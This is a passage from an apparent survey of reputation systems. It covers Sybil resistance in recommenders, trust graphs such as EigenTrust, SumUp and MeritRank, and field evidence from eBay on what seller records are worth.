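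A modest cost per account greatly reduces the number of correct ratings an honest rater needs. If an account costs a dollar and no attacker would spend more than $100,000, the system can set *n* at 100,000, and the honest rater in the example needs 43 correct ratings. If an account costs $100, *n* is 1,000 and the rater needs 22. An identity check that fraudsters can get round at some expense may therefore be good enough, as long as the operator can estimate how many accounts an attacker could afford. Prost similarly concludes that in scientific publishing networks, limits on how much an account may do, and penalties larger than the rewards, work only if identities cost something.

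### Starting everyone at zero

DSybil, a 2009 design by Yu and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by giving new accounts no influence. It recommends items such as news stories to a user based on other people's votes. Every other account starts with zero trust from that user. DSybil recommends an item if the user's combined trust in its voters passes a threshold, and picks one at random if no item passes.

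When a random pick turns out to be good, the voters for it who had no trust share a total starting trust equal to half the threshold, and then the trust of everyone who voted for it doubles. When an item turns out to be bad, its voters' trust halves. Votes for a good item that had already passed the threshold add no trust, since Alice would have found it anyway, so fake accounts cannot build trust by voting for items that are already popular.

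The influence limiter gives each new name its own allowance, while in DSybil new names share a single fixed allowance. Yu and colleagues prove that DSybil hands out this allowance only a limited number of times. Even if Alice faces an endless supply of new names over the years, she therefore consumes at most on the order of *D* log *M* bad items. Here *M* is the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one item, and *D* is the number of like-minded honest voters needed to cover a good share, such as 60%, of the good items.

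In tests on a year of data from Digg, about 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad when each item had up to 10 billion fake voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones. For a user who had been on the system for a month before the attack began, the figure was 4%. Digg is a favourable case because its items are simply good or bad, its users read many stories, and a few prolific voters cover much of the good material. Someone who visits a site once a month would have little chance to build up trust in any voters.

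The guarantee still depends on a cap on *M*, the number of fake accounts. Yu and colleagues suggest requiring every voting account to solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week once votes on an item pass a threshold such as a billion. A week has 10,080 minutes, so a network of a million hijacked computers could support about 10 billion accounts. Douceur showed that this kind of resource test cannot enforce one account per person, but DSybil can use it because its losses rise only with the logarithm of *M*.

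### Damage that the limiter does not count

The influence limiter's ceiling applies only to immediate damage, meaning the change in a prediction as soon as a rating arrives. A rating can also affect how the system processes later ratings, since many recommenders use patterns across everyone's ratings. An attacker could choose ratings that cause the system to make a wrong prediction when the next honest rating arrives, and the honest rater would lose allowance for the mistake.

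Traders in prediction markets can mislead later traders in a similar way, but Resnick and Sami consider the threat more serious in recommender systems. Recommender systems often use well-known algorithms, so an attacker can easily work out how a rating will affect later predictions. Resnick and Sami left protection against such attacks as an open problem.

The limiter also gets no feedback on items that the target never tries. An account that gives a good film a bad rating may put the target off watching it, in which case the account loses nothing. Resnick and Sami list adjusting for this selection among the remaining problems.

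### Pooling everyone's experience

The influence limiter and DSybil both need the same person to judge the same raters repeatedly, but in a large marketplace a buyer may never hear from the same reviewer twice. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) gives a protocol for this situation, where people use everyone's past reports to decide whether to deal with each other or with a merchant.

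Its motivating example is an exchange of favours. People occasionally have a chance to do each other a favour, but nobody else can tell whether one took place. Suppose a favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the recipient. They report payoffs of −1 and 3, and the recipient pays the giver half the difference, 2. Each ends up with 1, and the protocol records a gain of 1 for the pair.

A cheat might accept the favour and report a benefit of 0. The payment would then be only 0.5, and the protocol would record a loss of 0.5 for the pair. Because of such losses, the protocol recommends fewer dealings with the cheat, and nobody has to decide who told the truth. If people cannot pay each other, the protocol can track obligations in an internal currency, as long as people have equal chances to give and to receive.

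The protocol keeps a table with one entry for each pair of accounts: the probability that they should deal with each other when they next meet. Every entry starts at 1. As reports come in, the protocol calculates two numbers for each pair:

- The join rate *J* is high when both accounts appear to belong to a group whose members do well with one another.
- The cut rate *C* is high when one account appears to belong to such a group and the other does not.

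It then replaces the pair's probability *P* with

(1 − J − C)P + J.

If *J* is 0.06 and *C* is 0.02, the probability falls from 1 to 0.98, then to 0.96, and eventually settles at *J*/(*J* + *C*), which is 0.75. The later version of the protocol in Christiano's doctoral thesis, *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (2017), goes straight to this final value.

Ideally, the protocol would find *J* and *C* by comparing every possible group of accounts, but 100 accounts form 2¹⁰⁰ groups, or about 10³⁰. Christiano instead tracks only how likely each pair of accounts is to belong together. A computer can do this calculation in a feasible amount of time using semidefinite programming, a method for finding the best matrix that meets certain conditions.

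The system protects honest accounts by setting the probability of dealing to *J*/(*J* + *C*). Together, *J* and *C* define a proposal to deal with probability *J*, refuse with probability *C*, and otherwise carry on as before. Adopting this proposal leaves a probability of *J*/(*J* + *C*) unchanged, so it gains nothing. But Christiano proves that adopting such proposals gains almost as much as any one group could have gained by dealing with all its own members and refusing everyone else, so no group could have gained much that way.

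### What the protocol guarantees

Take any set of accounts whose members report honestly. Christiano compares their total payoff with what they would have earned if they had known one another from the start and dealt only among themselves. With *N* accounts in the system and *k* interactions for each, the shortfall is at most on the order of

N × k^(2/3).

This guarantee holds for every group at once. If the protocol recommends restaurants, vegetarians and steak lovers can both get good recommendations without anyone deciding whose reviews are honest. The guarantee also holds against attackers who coordinate perfectly and know everything about the system, and it covers all of a group's losses, including those from indirect manipulation that the influence limiter misses.

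Dividing by *N* gives a loss on the order of *k*^(2/3) per account, and the system's designer has to allow for that much damage from each dishonest one. The figure comes from balancing two sources of loss. The protocol has to keep interacting with distrusted accounts occasionally to detect any that were misjudged. Doing so a tenth of the time over 1,000 interactions risks 100 losses per account. Doing so less often slows learning and increases the loss from learning. Under Christiano's formula, this second loss is also about 100 per account when the rate is a tenth.

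Christiano also proved that any protocol with this kind of guarantee must allow a shortfall on the order of *k*^(1/2) per account. If every dealing with every partner is a coin toss that pays +1 or −1, no protocol can earn anything on average. But the total over 100 dealings with one partner will typically end up about 8 above or below zero. In hindsight, one can pick out a group of partners whose totals all happened to finish above zero, and a guarantee that covers every group has to cover that one too.

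| Interactions per account (k) | Cost per account under the protocol, k^(2/3) | Unavoidable cost per account, k^(1/2) | Protocol's cost as a share of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 10 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 464 | 100 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

These figures ignore constant factors, which could make the true values several times larger or smaller. Christiano thought a better protocol could probably reach the lower figure, and that such improvements might cut the number of interactions each person needs in the favour example from tens of thousands to hundreds. The later thesis does not close the gap.

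Christiano describes the protocol as working even when a large majority of users are malicious, but how soon it works depends heavily on the size of that majority. Suppose that people meet at random and each interaction between two honest people is worth 1. By the formula above, again without constants, honest users are guaranteed a positive total after about 64 interactions each if half of the accounts are honest, and after about a million each if only a tenth are.

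Information about who knows whom can reduce the harm from fake accounts. The protocol in Christiano's thesis can start from a map of friendships and assume that friends are likely to belong to the same group. If everyone has 100 friends and only 1% of honest users' friends are dishonest, the bound on the harm falls by about 60%. Part of the bound still grows with the number of accounts, so the map does not remove the harm entirely.

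### What the two approaches assume

The influence limiter bounds the harm per account much more tightly than Christiano's protocol does, because it relies on a single target who judges the same raters repeatedly. In the example, a dishonest account can do that target at most 0.01 of net damage, whereas Christiano's protocol with *k* at 1,000 allows a loss of about 100 interactions. The units differ, but an error of 0.01 on one prediction is far smaller than 100 bad deals.

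| | Resnick and Sami's influence limiter | Yu and colleagues' DSybil | Christiano's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose experience counts | One target's | One user's | Everyone's, pooled |
| What it needs from honest people | Nothing for the damage limit; accurate raters for good predictions | A few prolific voters who share the user's taste | Truthful reports from the members of the group |
| Limit on harm | *c/n* per account | Order of *D* log *M* bad items in total | Order of *k*^(2/3) per account |
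| Harm it leaves out | Indirect manipulation and items never tried | Any outside the user's own choices | None of the group's losses from its dealings |
| Effect of unlimited new names | Unlimited damage | Limited damage, if few enough vote on one item | Unlimited damage |

The two approaches also create different incentives. In the influence limiter, raters gain the most influence by rating honestly. In Christiano's protocol, people's payments depend on the payoffs they report, so anyone can gain in the short run by understating how much they benefited. Others will stop dealing with someone who does this too often, but they can still gain by understating a little. Christiano shows that no protocol with the same guarantee can remove this temptation entirely, because of a theorem by the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite. They proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation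 private, no bargaining rule can ensure that every worthwhile sale goes through unless a third party provides a subsidy.

The influence limiter is also far easier to run. It needs one number per rater for each target and a short calculation for each rating. Christiano's protocol has to solve a semidefinite programme at every decision, which takes time that grows faster than the square of the number of users. For a million users, that means more than a trillion steps per decision. Christiano hoped that faster methods would make the protocol practical but did not have one.

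### Why a limit per account is not enough

A limit on the harm each account can do protects a community only if something also limits the number of accounts. Suppose that 10,000 honest people have 1,000 interactions apiece, each worth 1 unit, for a total of 10 million. Under Christiano's bound, 1,000 fake accounts could cause losses of about 100,000, or 1% of that total. With 100,000 fake accounts, the possible loss is about 10 million, the entire total, so the bound guarantees nothing.

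Christiano acknowledged that the bounds were too weak to discourage an attacker who can easily create accounts, and suggested a deposit. In each dealing with an established member, a newcomer would put down enough to cover the worst they could do, and get it back if the dealing went well. A charge for the whole protocol would have to match the damage an account can do, which is about 100 interactions' worth for an account that expects to have 1,000. That is a lot for an honest newcomer to pay. The thesis leaves open how to design an entry fee that would fully compensate honest users.

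## Can a trust score withstand fake accounts that vouch for one another?

When accounts are free to open, many systems base an account's standing on who vouches for it. An attacker can open a million accounts and have them praise one another, but cannot make honest people join in. The challenge is to design a score that counts praise from honest people and ignores the rest.

Such systems treat a community as a network in which each rating is a link. If Alice has bought from Bob and was satisfied, a link runs from Alice to Bob, often with a number for how much she trusts him. Most members of a large community have never dealt with one another, so the systems also rely on *transitive trust*, meaning that if Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, Alice has some reason to trust Carol.

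### Turning links into one score

PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, gives every page a score. It models an imaginary surfer who usually clicks a random link on the current page but sometimes (commonly 15% of the time) jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run, so a link from a frequently visited page counts for more than a link from a rarely visited one.

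EigenTrust, a 2003 design for file-sharing networks, applies the same idea to ratings. Suppose Alice has had 8 good downloads and 2 bad ones from Bob, 3 good and 1 bad from Carol, and 1 good and 4 bad from Dan. EigenTrust subtracts the bad from the good, which gives 6, 2 and −3, and changes negative results to zero. It then scales the numbers to add up to 1, so Bob gets 0.75 of Alice's trust, Carol 0.25 and Dan nothing. The random walk moves from account to account in these proportions.

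An attacker can raise an account's PageRank score by trapping the random walk that determines it. Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, gives an example with three accounts. Account 1 links to accounts 2 and 3, account 2 links to account 3, and account 3 links back to account 1. Account 2 has a PageRank score of 0.21. Its owner then drops the link to account 3, creates one fake account (a Sybil), and links it and account 2 to each other. A walk that reaches account 2 now moves back and forth between the pair until the next random jump, and account 2's score rises to 0.41.

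More Sybils help the attacker further, because each one is another place where a random jump can land. EigenTrust removes this advantage by restarting the walk only at a short list of *pre-trusted* accounts, such as those of the network's founders. The table shows account 2's score under both rules if account 1 is the only pre-trusted account and 15% of steps are restarts.

| Sybils created by account 2 | Restart at any account | Restart only at account 1 |
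|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| One | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Very many | 0.46 | 0.36 |

With pre-trusted accounts, the first Sybil still nearly doubles the attacker's score, but the second adds nothing further. If restarts can land anywhere, enough Sybils also push the scores of the two honest accounts towards zero.

Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, tested EigenTrust in a simulated marketplace and rejected its designers' claim that it resists collusion. Fifty fake accounts, or Sybils, more than doubled an attacker's score, and when members of a clique gave one another top ratings, all their scores rose. Traupman also criticised how EigenTrust treats honest ratings, because scores grow with the number of good dealings and so favour experienced sellers over trustworthy ones. A seller who satisfies 300 buyers and cheats 100 others collects the same 300 endorsements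 as one who satisfies 300 and cheats nobody.

The pre-trusted accounts created another weakness. Sybils that belonged to a pre-trusted member had scores nine times higher, on average, than other attackers' Sybils. A corrupt pre-trusted member could create many high-scoring accounts while their own score fell by about 5%. Tang adds that nobody has explained where the pre-trusted accounts should come from or how a network can be sure that none are malicious.

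Traupman's remedy, Relative Rank, compares an account's EigenTrust score with the best scores among accounts that have received the same number of ratings. A cheat with many ratings then ranks poorly against honest sellers with just as many. In Traupman's tests, ordinary members could not raise their Relative Rank by creating fake accounts (Sybils).

### Copying the whole network

These attacks exploit particular formulas, but Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of formulas is vulnerable. Their theorem covers *symmetric reputation functions*, which calculate scores only from the pattern of ratings, with no privileged starting point. A function is *sybilproof* if nobody gains by adding identifiers of their own. No symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, except useless ones that give every account the same score.

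Tang sketches the proof, which consists of a single attack. Suppose Alice has the highest score in a network and Mallory ranks below her. Mallory creates one Sybil for every other account and copies all the links, so if Bob rates Alice, Sybil Bob rates Sybil Alice. Mallory's own account connects the two halves, with the same links to the Sybils as to the real accounts. Mallory can do this alone, because every new link starts from an account Mallory controls.

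The real network and Mallory's fake copy now have the same pattern of links and are joined at Mallory. That pattern doesn't show which one is real. A symmetric scoring function uses only the pattern, so it must give Sybil Alice the same score as Alice. Mallory, who ranked below Alice, now controls an account that ties with her. With ten copies, Mallory would control ten of the eleven accounts tied at that score.

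In a network of a million accounts, this attack requires 999,999 Sybils and knowledge of everyone's ratings. The attack shows that some profitable attack always exists, whatever the formula, but not that any profitable attack needs few resources. In Tang's example, one Sybil was enough to attack PageRank.

### Starting from one account

Mallory's copy fails if Alice calculates scores outward from her own account. Mallory can create a Sybil Alice with all the right links, but the calculation starts from the real Alice and reaches the copy only through trust that honest accounts have given Mallory. Each user then has a personal set of scores, so Carol may rank high in Alice's and have no standing in Dave's.

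A trust score needs a privileged starting point to withstand fake accounts, but having one is not enough. Traupman argues that the theorem applies to EigenTrust because its list of pre-trusted accounts is the same for everybody. Strictly, it does not apply, because the theorem covers only scores that depend solely on the pattern of links, and EigenTrust also favours the accounts on its list. Even so, account 2 can still raise its score through the loop with its Sybil.

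Sheldon and Hopcroft's 2007 design, which Tang also describes, removes the benefit of loops. It scores an account by the chance that a walk from the starting point reaches it at all before the next restart. In the three-account network, a walk from account 1 reaches account 2 with probability 0.67. Account 2 can't change this probability through its own links, because the walk follows them only after reaching account 2.

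But the Sybils also have scores. If account 2 links only to a Sybil, that Sybil scores 85% of 0.67, or 0.57. If the first Sybil links to a second, the second scores 0.48, and so on. The scores of an endless chain of Sybils add up to almost 3.8. None of them exceeds the score of account 2, but an attacker who can use every account in the chain has far more total standing than before.

### What two units of trust can buy

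*Maximum flow* shows most simply how a design can cap that total. It treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust one account places in another. An account's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the starting point without exceeding any pipe's capacity.

Suppose that Alice trusts Bob and Carol with 5 units each, and each of them trusts Mallory with 1. Alice calculates Mallory's score as 2. Mallory now creates 100 Sybils and trusts each of them with 1,000 units. Every route from Alice to a Sybil still runs through Bob's or Carol's link to Mallory. Those two links together carry 2 units, so the Sybils can receive only 2 units in total, however many Mallory creates. The two links are *attack edges*, links of trust from an honest account to one the attacker controls.

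This limit holds only if the system calculates one flow to all the Sybils together. If it scores them one at a time, each Sybil can receive the full 2 units, as Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) point out in *MeritRank*. A file-sharing network that gave a free download to every account with a score of 2 would then give Mallory 100 free downloads. To keep the limit, the network has to make each download use up some of the trust that led to it.

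Designers also have to decide whether to protect an account's score or its rank. A score is *value-sybilproof* if Sybils cannot give their owner an account with a higher score than the owner had before. It is *rank-sybilproof* if they cannot lift the owner above someone who used to rank higher. A network that gives faster downloads to everyone above a fixed score needs a value-sybilproof score, and a search engine needs a rank-sybilproof one.

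Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say that maximum flow stops attackers from manipulating either their score or their rank. This is true if the attacker only adds accounts and links, but an attacker can also remove links. Suppose Mallory receives 2 units of trust in total from Bob and Carol and passes them on to Dan, whom Bob also trusts directly with 1 unit. Dan's score is then 3 and Mallory's is 2. If Mallory withdraws that trust, Dan's score falls to 1 and Mallory's stays at 2, so Mallory outranks Dan without raising any score or creating a fake account.

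### Counting votes with limited trust

Advogato, a community site for free-software developers that opened in 1999, decided whom to accept as a member in good standing by sending units of trust from a few seed accounts along the certificates that members gave one another. Each accepted account used up one unit, and members farther from the seeds could pass on less trust. An honest member with a capacity of 12 could therefore pass on 11 units. If an attacker fooled that member, the site would accept at most 11 of the attacker's accounts, however many there were.

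Advogato's method works for admitting a limited group. Tran, Min and colleagues (2009) object in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* that it accepts only a small set of accounts, so a site that used it to count votes would exclude most of its users. They designed SumUp to count votes from anyone while limiting the number of bogus ones.

SumUp collects votes on an item, such as a news story, on behalf of one trusted account, the collector. Each vote travels to the collector along links of trust and uses one unit of capacity on every link it crosses. If every link had a capacity of 1, a collector with four links could receive only four votes. Raising all the capacities would let in more honest votes but also more bogus ones.

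SumUp resolves this by raising capacity only near the collector. It hands out tickets roughly in line with the number of honest voters. The collector divides them among its links, and each account that receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among its outward links. A link's capacity is the number of tickets sent along it, plus one. For example, a collector with 6 tickets and two links sends 3 along each. An account that receives 3 tickets keeps one and, if it has three outward links, sends one ticket along each of two of them. Those two links have a capacity of 2, and the third has a capacity of 1. The tickets run out a few steps from the collector, so every link beyond that point can carry only one vote.

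Honest voters are spread across the network, and their votes reach the collector's neighbourhood by many routes, but Sybil votes must all cross the attack edges, each of which can carry at most one vote if it lies outside that neighbourhood. SumUp also keeps no more than three incoming links per account, which reduces the number of attack edges an attacker can use on any one account.

Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on maps of the YouTube (446,000 accounts) and Flickr (1.5 million) social networks, and on an artificial network of 3 million. They gave the attacker 100 links from randomly chosen honest accounts, called attack edges. When fewer than 1% of honest users voted, SumUp counted about one bogus vote per attack edge and more than 90% of the honest votes. When 10% voted, it still counted over 80% of the honest votes.

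The limit holds on average across collectors, but an unlucky collector can do much worse. With 800 tickets in the YouTube network, the neighbourhood holds about 800 of the 446,000 accounts, so at least one of 100 random attack edges has up to an 18% chance of falling inside it. In the worst case that Tran and colleagues simulated, one of the collector's own four links led to the attacker, who cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones.

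SumUp uses feedback from the vote collector to limit bogus votes. When the collector marks a vote as bogus, SumUp penalises every link on the route the vote took, since penalising only the fake account would achieve nothing. The attacker's capacity fell from 800 votes to 97 after one round, and SumUp had removed 90% of the attack edges after twelve rounds. It restores removed links slowly, because some honest people lose theirs after trusting the wrong neighbour. The collector also has to recognise bogus votes, which is easy when they promote a virus but hard when they promote a dull article.

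### Detecting Sybils and tolerating them

Other designs use the same networks to decide which accounts are fake. In SybilLimit, each account sends short random walks along links of trust and accepts a stranger whose walks meet its own. Walks from honest accounts rarely cross the few attack edges, so they mostly meet one another and miss the Sybils. This is Sybil *detection*. SumUp uses Sybil *tolerance*, which limits what accounts can achieve together without deciding which ones are fake.

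In a network of a million users, SybilLimit accepts 10 to 30 fake accounts, or Sybils, per attack edge (a link between an honest account and a Sybil). Once accepted, Sybils can vote on everything, so Tran and colleagues measured about 30 bogus votes per attack edge for SybilLimit and about one for SumUp on the same YouTube network. Nasrulin and colleagues object more generally that detection works only while Sybils behave differently from honest accounts, which they don't have to do.

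The harm a mistake does also differs between the two aims, as Tran and colleagues' test on Digg suggests. They ran SumUp on Digg's records from 2004 to 2008, with the account of the site's founder, Kevin Rose, as collector. For about 0.5% of the articles that Digg had marked as popular, SumUp counted less than half of the votes, which Tran and colleagues took as a sign of attack. They inspected 30 of these articles by hand. In ten, more than 30% of the votes came from accounts registered on the day the article appeared, and a few others were advertisements or had suspiciously few votes. But 15 showed no obvious sign of an attack. SumUp would have left out some of those 15 articles' votes if it were used to count votes, but it might have accused their supporters of fraud if it were used as a detector.

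Some of the patterns were hard to explain as honest voting. On five articles, a single voter had links to around 30 accounts that also voted for the article. Those accounts had similar names and were all created on the day it was posted. Articles for which SumUp counted a small share of the votes also received more "bury" votes, Digg's term for votes against, after they reached the front page.

### When members spend their standing

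A web page can attract millions of visitors without losing rank. But on networks where members do work for one another, such as sending files or relaying data, an account's score rises with the work it does and falls with the work it receives. Seuken and Parkes (2011) study such scores in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*.

Sybils are much more useful in such a system. Suppose that Mallory does 10 units of work for Alice and takes 10 units in return, which leaves them even. Mallory then tells Alice that a newcomer, really a Sybil, has done 10 units of work for Mallory. If Alice believes this, she will help the newcomer. When the Sybil has used up its credit, Mallory abandons it and vouches for another.

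Seuken and Parkes prove that a successful attack of this kind exists against any system with four properties:

- An account that has neither done nor received any work has no effect on other accounts' scores.
- Only an account's position in the network matters, and its name does not.
- In at least some situations, one member's good report about a stranger raises the stranger's score.
- Nobody gains by lying about their own dealings.

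The proof compares a Sybil with a real stranger. By the third property, there is a situation in which Mallory's report about a real stranger would persuade Alice to help that stranger. By the first two, a new Sybil looks the same to Alice as the stranger does, so the same report would persuade her to help the Sybil, although no work took place.

A system could resist fake accounts by requiring more than one report. Seuken and Parkes show how to convert an existing system by recalculating each score with every possible group of up to *K* accounts removed and using the lowest result. An attacker with *K* or fewer fake accounts then cannot gain unlimited help. If most people can easily get only two internet addresses, one at home and one at work, setting *K* to 2 may be enough. But a newcomer with only two people vouching for them then gets no credit, because one of the recalculations removes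 both. If members meet at random, the chance that enough people vouch for a newcomer falls exponentially as *K* rises.

Stannat and colleagues found a gap in Seuken and Parkes's main proof, which ignored the work an attacker must do to earn trust. Alice listens to Mallory only because Mallory once did 10 units of work for her, so if a Sybil obtains 1 unit of help, Mallory has still given more than she has gained. The impossibility result still holds under the added assumption that a second Sybil does not lower the first one's score. A thousand Sybils can then collect 1,000 units in return for the original 10. Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction.

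Maximum flow satisfies that extra assumption when it scores accounts one at a time, so it fails this test despite being value-sybilproof. Stannat and colleagues list conditions that do prevent unlimited gains. The most important is that accounts vouched for by the same member must share what a single one would have received. An honest member who brings 50 friends into the network therefore gives each of them a fiftieth of the standing that one friend would have had. The guarantee rules out unlimited gain from a fixed amount of work, but a system that let attackers take out 100 times what they put in would still satisfy it.

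These results concern invented dealings, and Stannat and colleagues leave honest reporting of real ones to other tools. They mention TrustChain, a shared ledger in which both parties sign the record of each dealing, so that neither can later alter it alone. TrustChain is still in use, and a new draft appeared in March 2026. Signatures stop Mallory from inventing a dealing with Bob, but Mallory's Sybils can sign any number of records with each other.

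### Is there a way to have everything?

Nasrulin and colleagues conjecture that a reputation system cannot be general, trustless and Sybil-resistant at once. By *general* they mean that it can evaluate any kind of contribution, and by *trustless* that it relies on no particular trusted party. They support the conjecture with three families of designs, each of which gives up one of the three:

| Design | General | Trustless | Sybil-resistant |
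|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted party checks identities and keeps the scores | Yes | No | Yes |
| Members prove their work cryptographically | No | Yes | Yes |
| Members rate one another | Yes | Yes | No |

Cryptographic proof works for tasks that a computer can check, such as storing a file, but cannot establish that someone gave good advice. The conjecture generalises from these three families and has not been proven, but it fits the designs described so far, since each one that limits Sybils starts from a trusted account.

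In response, Nasrulin and colleagues propose MeritRank, which tries to limit what fake accounts gain without eliminating the gain entirely. It reduces trust in two main ways. *Transitivity decay* weakens trust at every step away from the starting point, so long chains of fake accounts earn little. *Connectivity decay* lowers the score of accounts that the starting point can reach only through one particular intermediary, because attackers often connect to a community at a single point.

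Nasrulin and colleagues tested this on 153 weeks of activity by 2,057 participants in the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a cryptocurrency and whose members vote on its decisions. The simulated attacker was one of the ten most reputable members and added fake accounts every week after week 20. Both kinds of decay limited the attacker's gain, but connectivity decay distorted everyone else's scores less.

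A third measure, giving old ratings less weight over time, backfired. It is an obvious defence against people who rely on past good conduct, but it favours recent ratings, and an attacker can create new fake accounts with recent ratings every week.

The experiment also relied on a trusted starting point, an artificial seed account with links to the ten most reputable members at the time. Trust flowed from that account, so the system avoided a central authority but gave ten people a special position.

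### How scarce are links from honest people?

Flow-based limits work well only if attackers have few attack edges. Tran and colleagues justify this assumption by the human effort needed to form a link, which in their design reflects an offline relationship and requires both people's consent. Their tests do not check the assumption, because they give the attacker 100 edges and measure the results.

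An attacker might need only a few attack edges to promote an article on Digg. Half of all articles submitted there received no more than 2 votes, and 90% received no more than 15. With one bogus vote per attack edge, 20 edges would put an article ahead of that 90%. If one stranger in ten accepts a request to connect, 20 edges take about 200 requests. Outvoting the public on a popular article would be much harder, since half of those received at least 650 votes in total. But popular articles collected many of their votes after reaching the front page, so an attacker who only wants to get an article there would need fewer.

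The links available in practice are also weaker than the theory requires. On Digg, SumUp had to use "follow" links, which users created to see what someone had submitted. It is sensible to follow a stranger with good taste in news, but the link becomes an attack edge if the stranger later sells votes. Tran and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that people who manipulated Digg mostly promoted ordinary or even good articles for paying clients and worked on their own standing in the community, so they earned honest followers the same way other users did.

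Keeping only three incoming links per account doesn't stop an attacker who spreads attack edges across more accounts. An attacker with 10 attack edges to each of 10 accounts would keep 30 of the 100, but could keep them all by collecting each one on a separate account. A flow limit also doesn't help when a real member with a genuine record sells a vote, because no fake account is involved.

### Who loses when trust starts from chosen accounts

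People with no incoming links yet have no path to the starting point, so their votes do not count. On Digg, only about 15% of accounts belonged to the core, where every account could reach every other through follow links. Most of the rest had no followers. Accounts outside the core cast 12% of the votes, so leaving them out would have changed the totals little, but SumUp would have excluded the great majority of Digg's accounts.

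Whole communities can lose influence in the same way. If 5,000 speakers of a minority language use a site mostly among themselves, and only ten links lead to them from the rest of the network, SumUp counts about ten of their votes, however many of them vote. A flow calculation cannot distinguish them from 5,000 Sybils behind ten attack edges. Connectivity decay has a similar effect on a newcomer who knows just one member.

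Operators can reduce this bias by choosing seeds from many parts of the community, though each additional seed is another account that an attacker could corrupt. Alternatively, each user can serve as their own seed, which takes power away from a chosen few but leaves people with few connections vulnerable. Half of the Flickr accounts in SumUp's test had at most one link, and if that link leads to an attacker, every vote the user sees has passed through the attacker.

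## Do records improve behaviour on real platforms?

Researchers have repeatedly found that eBay buyers pay modestly more to sellers with good records. It is harder to establish whether sellers also behave better to keep a good record, because the main evidence about their conduct is the ratings themselves, and many unhappy buyers never leave one.

### What an established name is worth on eBay

Most studies of eBay compare prices across sellers with different records. But experienced sellers may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster and stock better goods, so it is hard to tell how much of a higher price is due to the record. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem with a field experiment. One of them, John Swanson, was a dealer in vintage postcards whose eBay account had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one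 negative. He opened seven new accounts and sold postcards under the old and new names for twelve weeks.

Swanson put together 200 pairs of similar lots, and a random device chose which lot in each pair went on sale under the old name. The two lots appeared in different weeks, and each new account had its own page layout and email address, so that bidders would not notice the experiment. Every buyer got the same service from the same dealer, so the names were the main thing that could cause a consistent price difference.

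Resnick and colleagues discarded two pairs because of a pricing error. Of the other 198, the old name did better in 81 and worse in 58, and 59 were ties. The old name sold 63% of its lots, against 56% for the new names. They estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller. Because there were so few sales, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from just below zero to about 18%.

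This premium is part of what a dishonest seller loses by starting again under a new name. Suppose a dealer sells 30 lots a week at $15 each. Losing 8.1% costs about $36 a week, or $730 if the disadvantage lasts 20 weeks, not counting sales lost because of the new name. That would deter the dealer from pocketing one week's payments ($450) but not two weeks' ($900). The experiment does not show how long the disadvantage lasts. By its end, the new accounts had at most 17 positive ratings each, and the gap had not measurably narrowed.

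A second experiment tested whether buyers avoid new sellers with bad ratings. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative comments on each, complaining that the goods were worse than described. Swanson then sold 35 more matched pairs. The comments had no detectable effect on what buyers were willing to pay, but an experiment of this size could only have detected a large effect, since 198 pairs were barely enough to detect a gap of 8%.

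In eBay sales from a single day in 1999, new sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating in 0.71% of their sales. For similar sellers with exactly one earlier complaint, the figure was 2.5%. Among sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, one old complaint made no detectable difference. A single complaint is therefore most informative about a seller with a short record, which is where the buyers in the experiment seem to have ignored it.

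Resnick and colleagues also reviewed 15 earlier studies, most of which found that better ratings brought higher prices or more sales. Golf club sellers with more than 675 positive comments earned about $46 more per sale than new sellers, over 10% of the average price. For collectible coins, a third negative rating cut the price by 11%. But three studies found no effect from positive ratings, and one found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003. Buyers seem to respond more to the displayed summary than to the details behind it.

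### After the first negative rating

Following the same sellers over time gives better evidence about conduct. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) tracked individual eBay sellers and found that their sales grew 5% a week before the first negative rating and fell 8% a week after it. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 163 after ten weeks of growth, or 43 after ten weeks of decline.

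Later negative ratings did much less damage to sales than a seller's first one, and they arrived 25% faster. Sellers may take less care once they lose their clean record, because they have less to protect. Alternatively, buyers may complain more readily about a seller whom somebody has already criticised. The first explanation would support the theory that records deter bad behaviour, since it implies that sellers took more care while their record was clean.

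Sellers with worse records were also more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) noted in an earlier version of the work, *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, that such sellers may come back under new identities. Departures are therefore weak evidence that ratings remove bad sellers from a market where new identities are easy to get, because they show only that ratings can give a seller reason to abandon a particular name.

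### Buyers who leave without complaining

The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that eBay's ratings left out much of what buyers experienced. The median seller had 100% positive ratings, and even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%. Yet more sales ended in a dispute than in a negative rating. Many dissatisfied buyers left no rating, and some stopped shopping on eBay.

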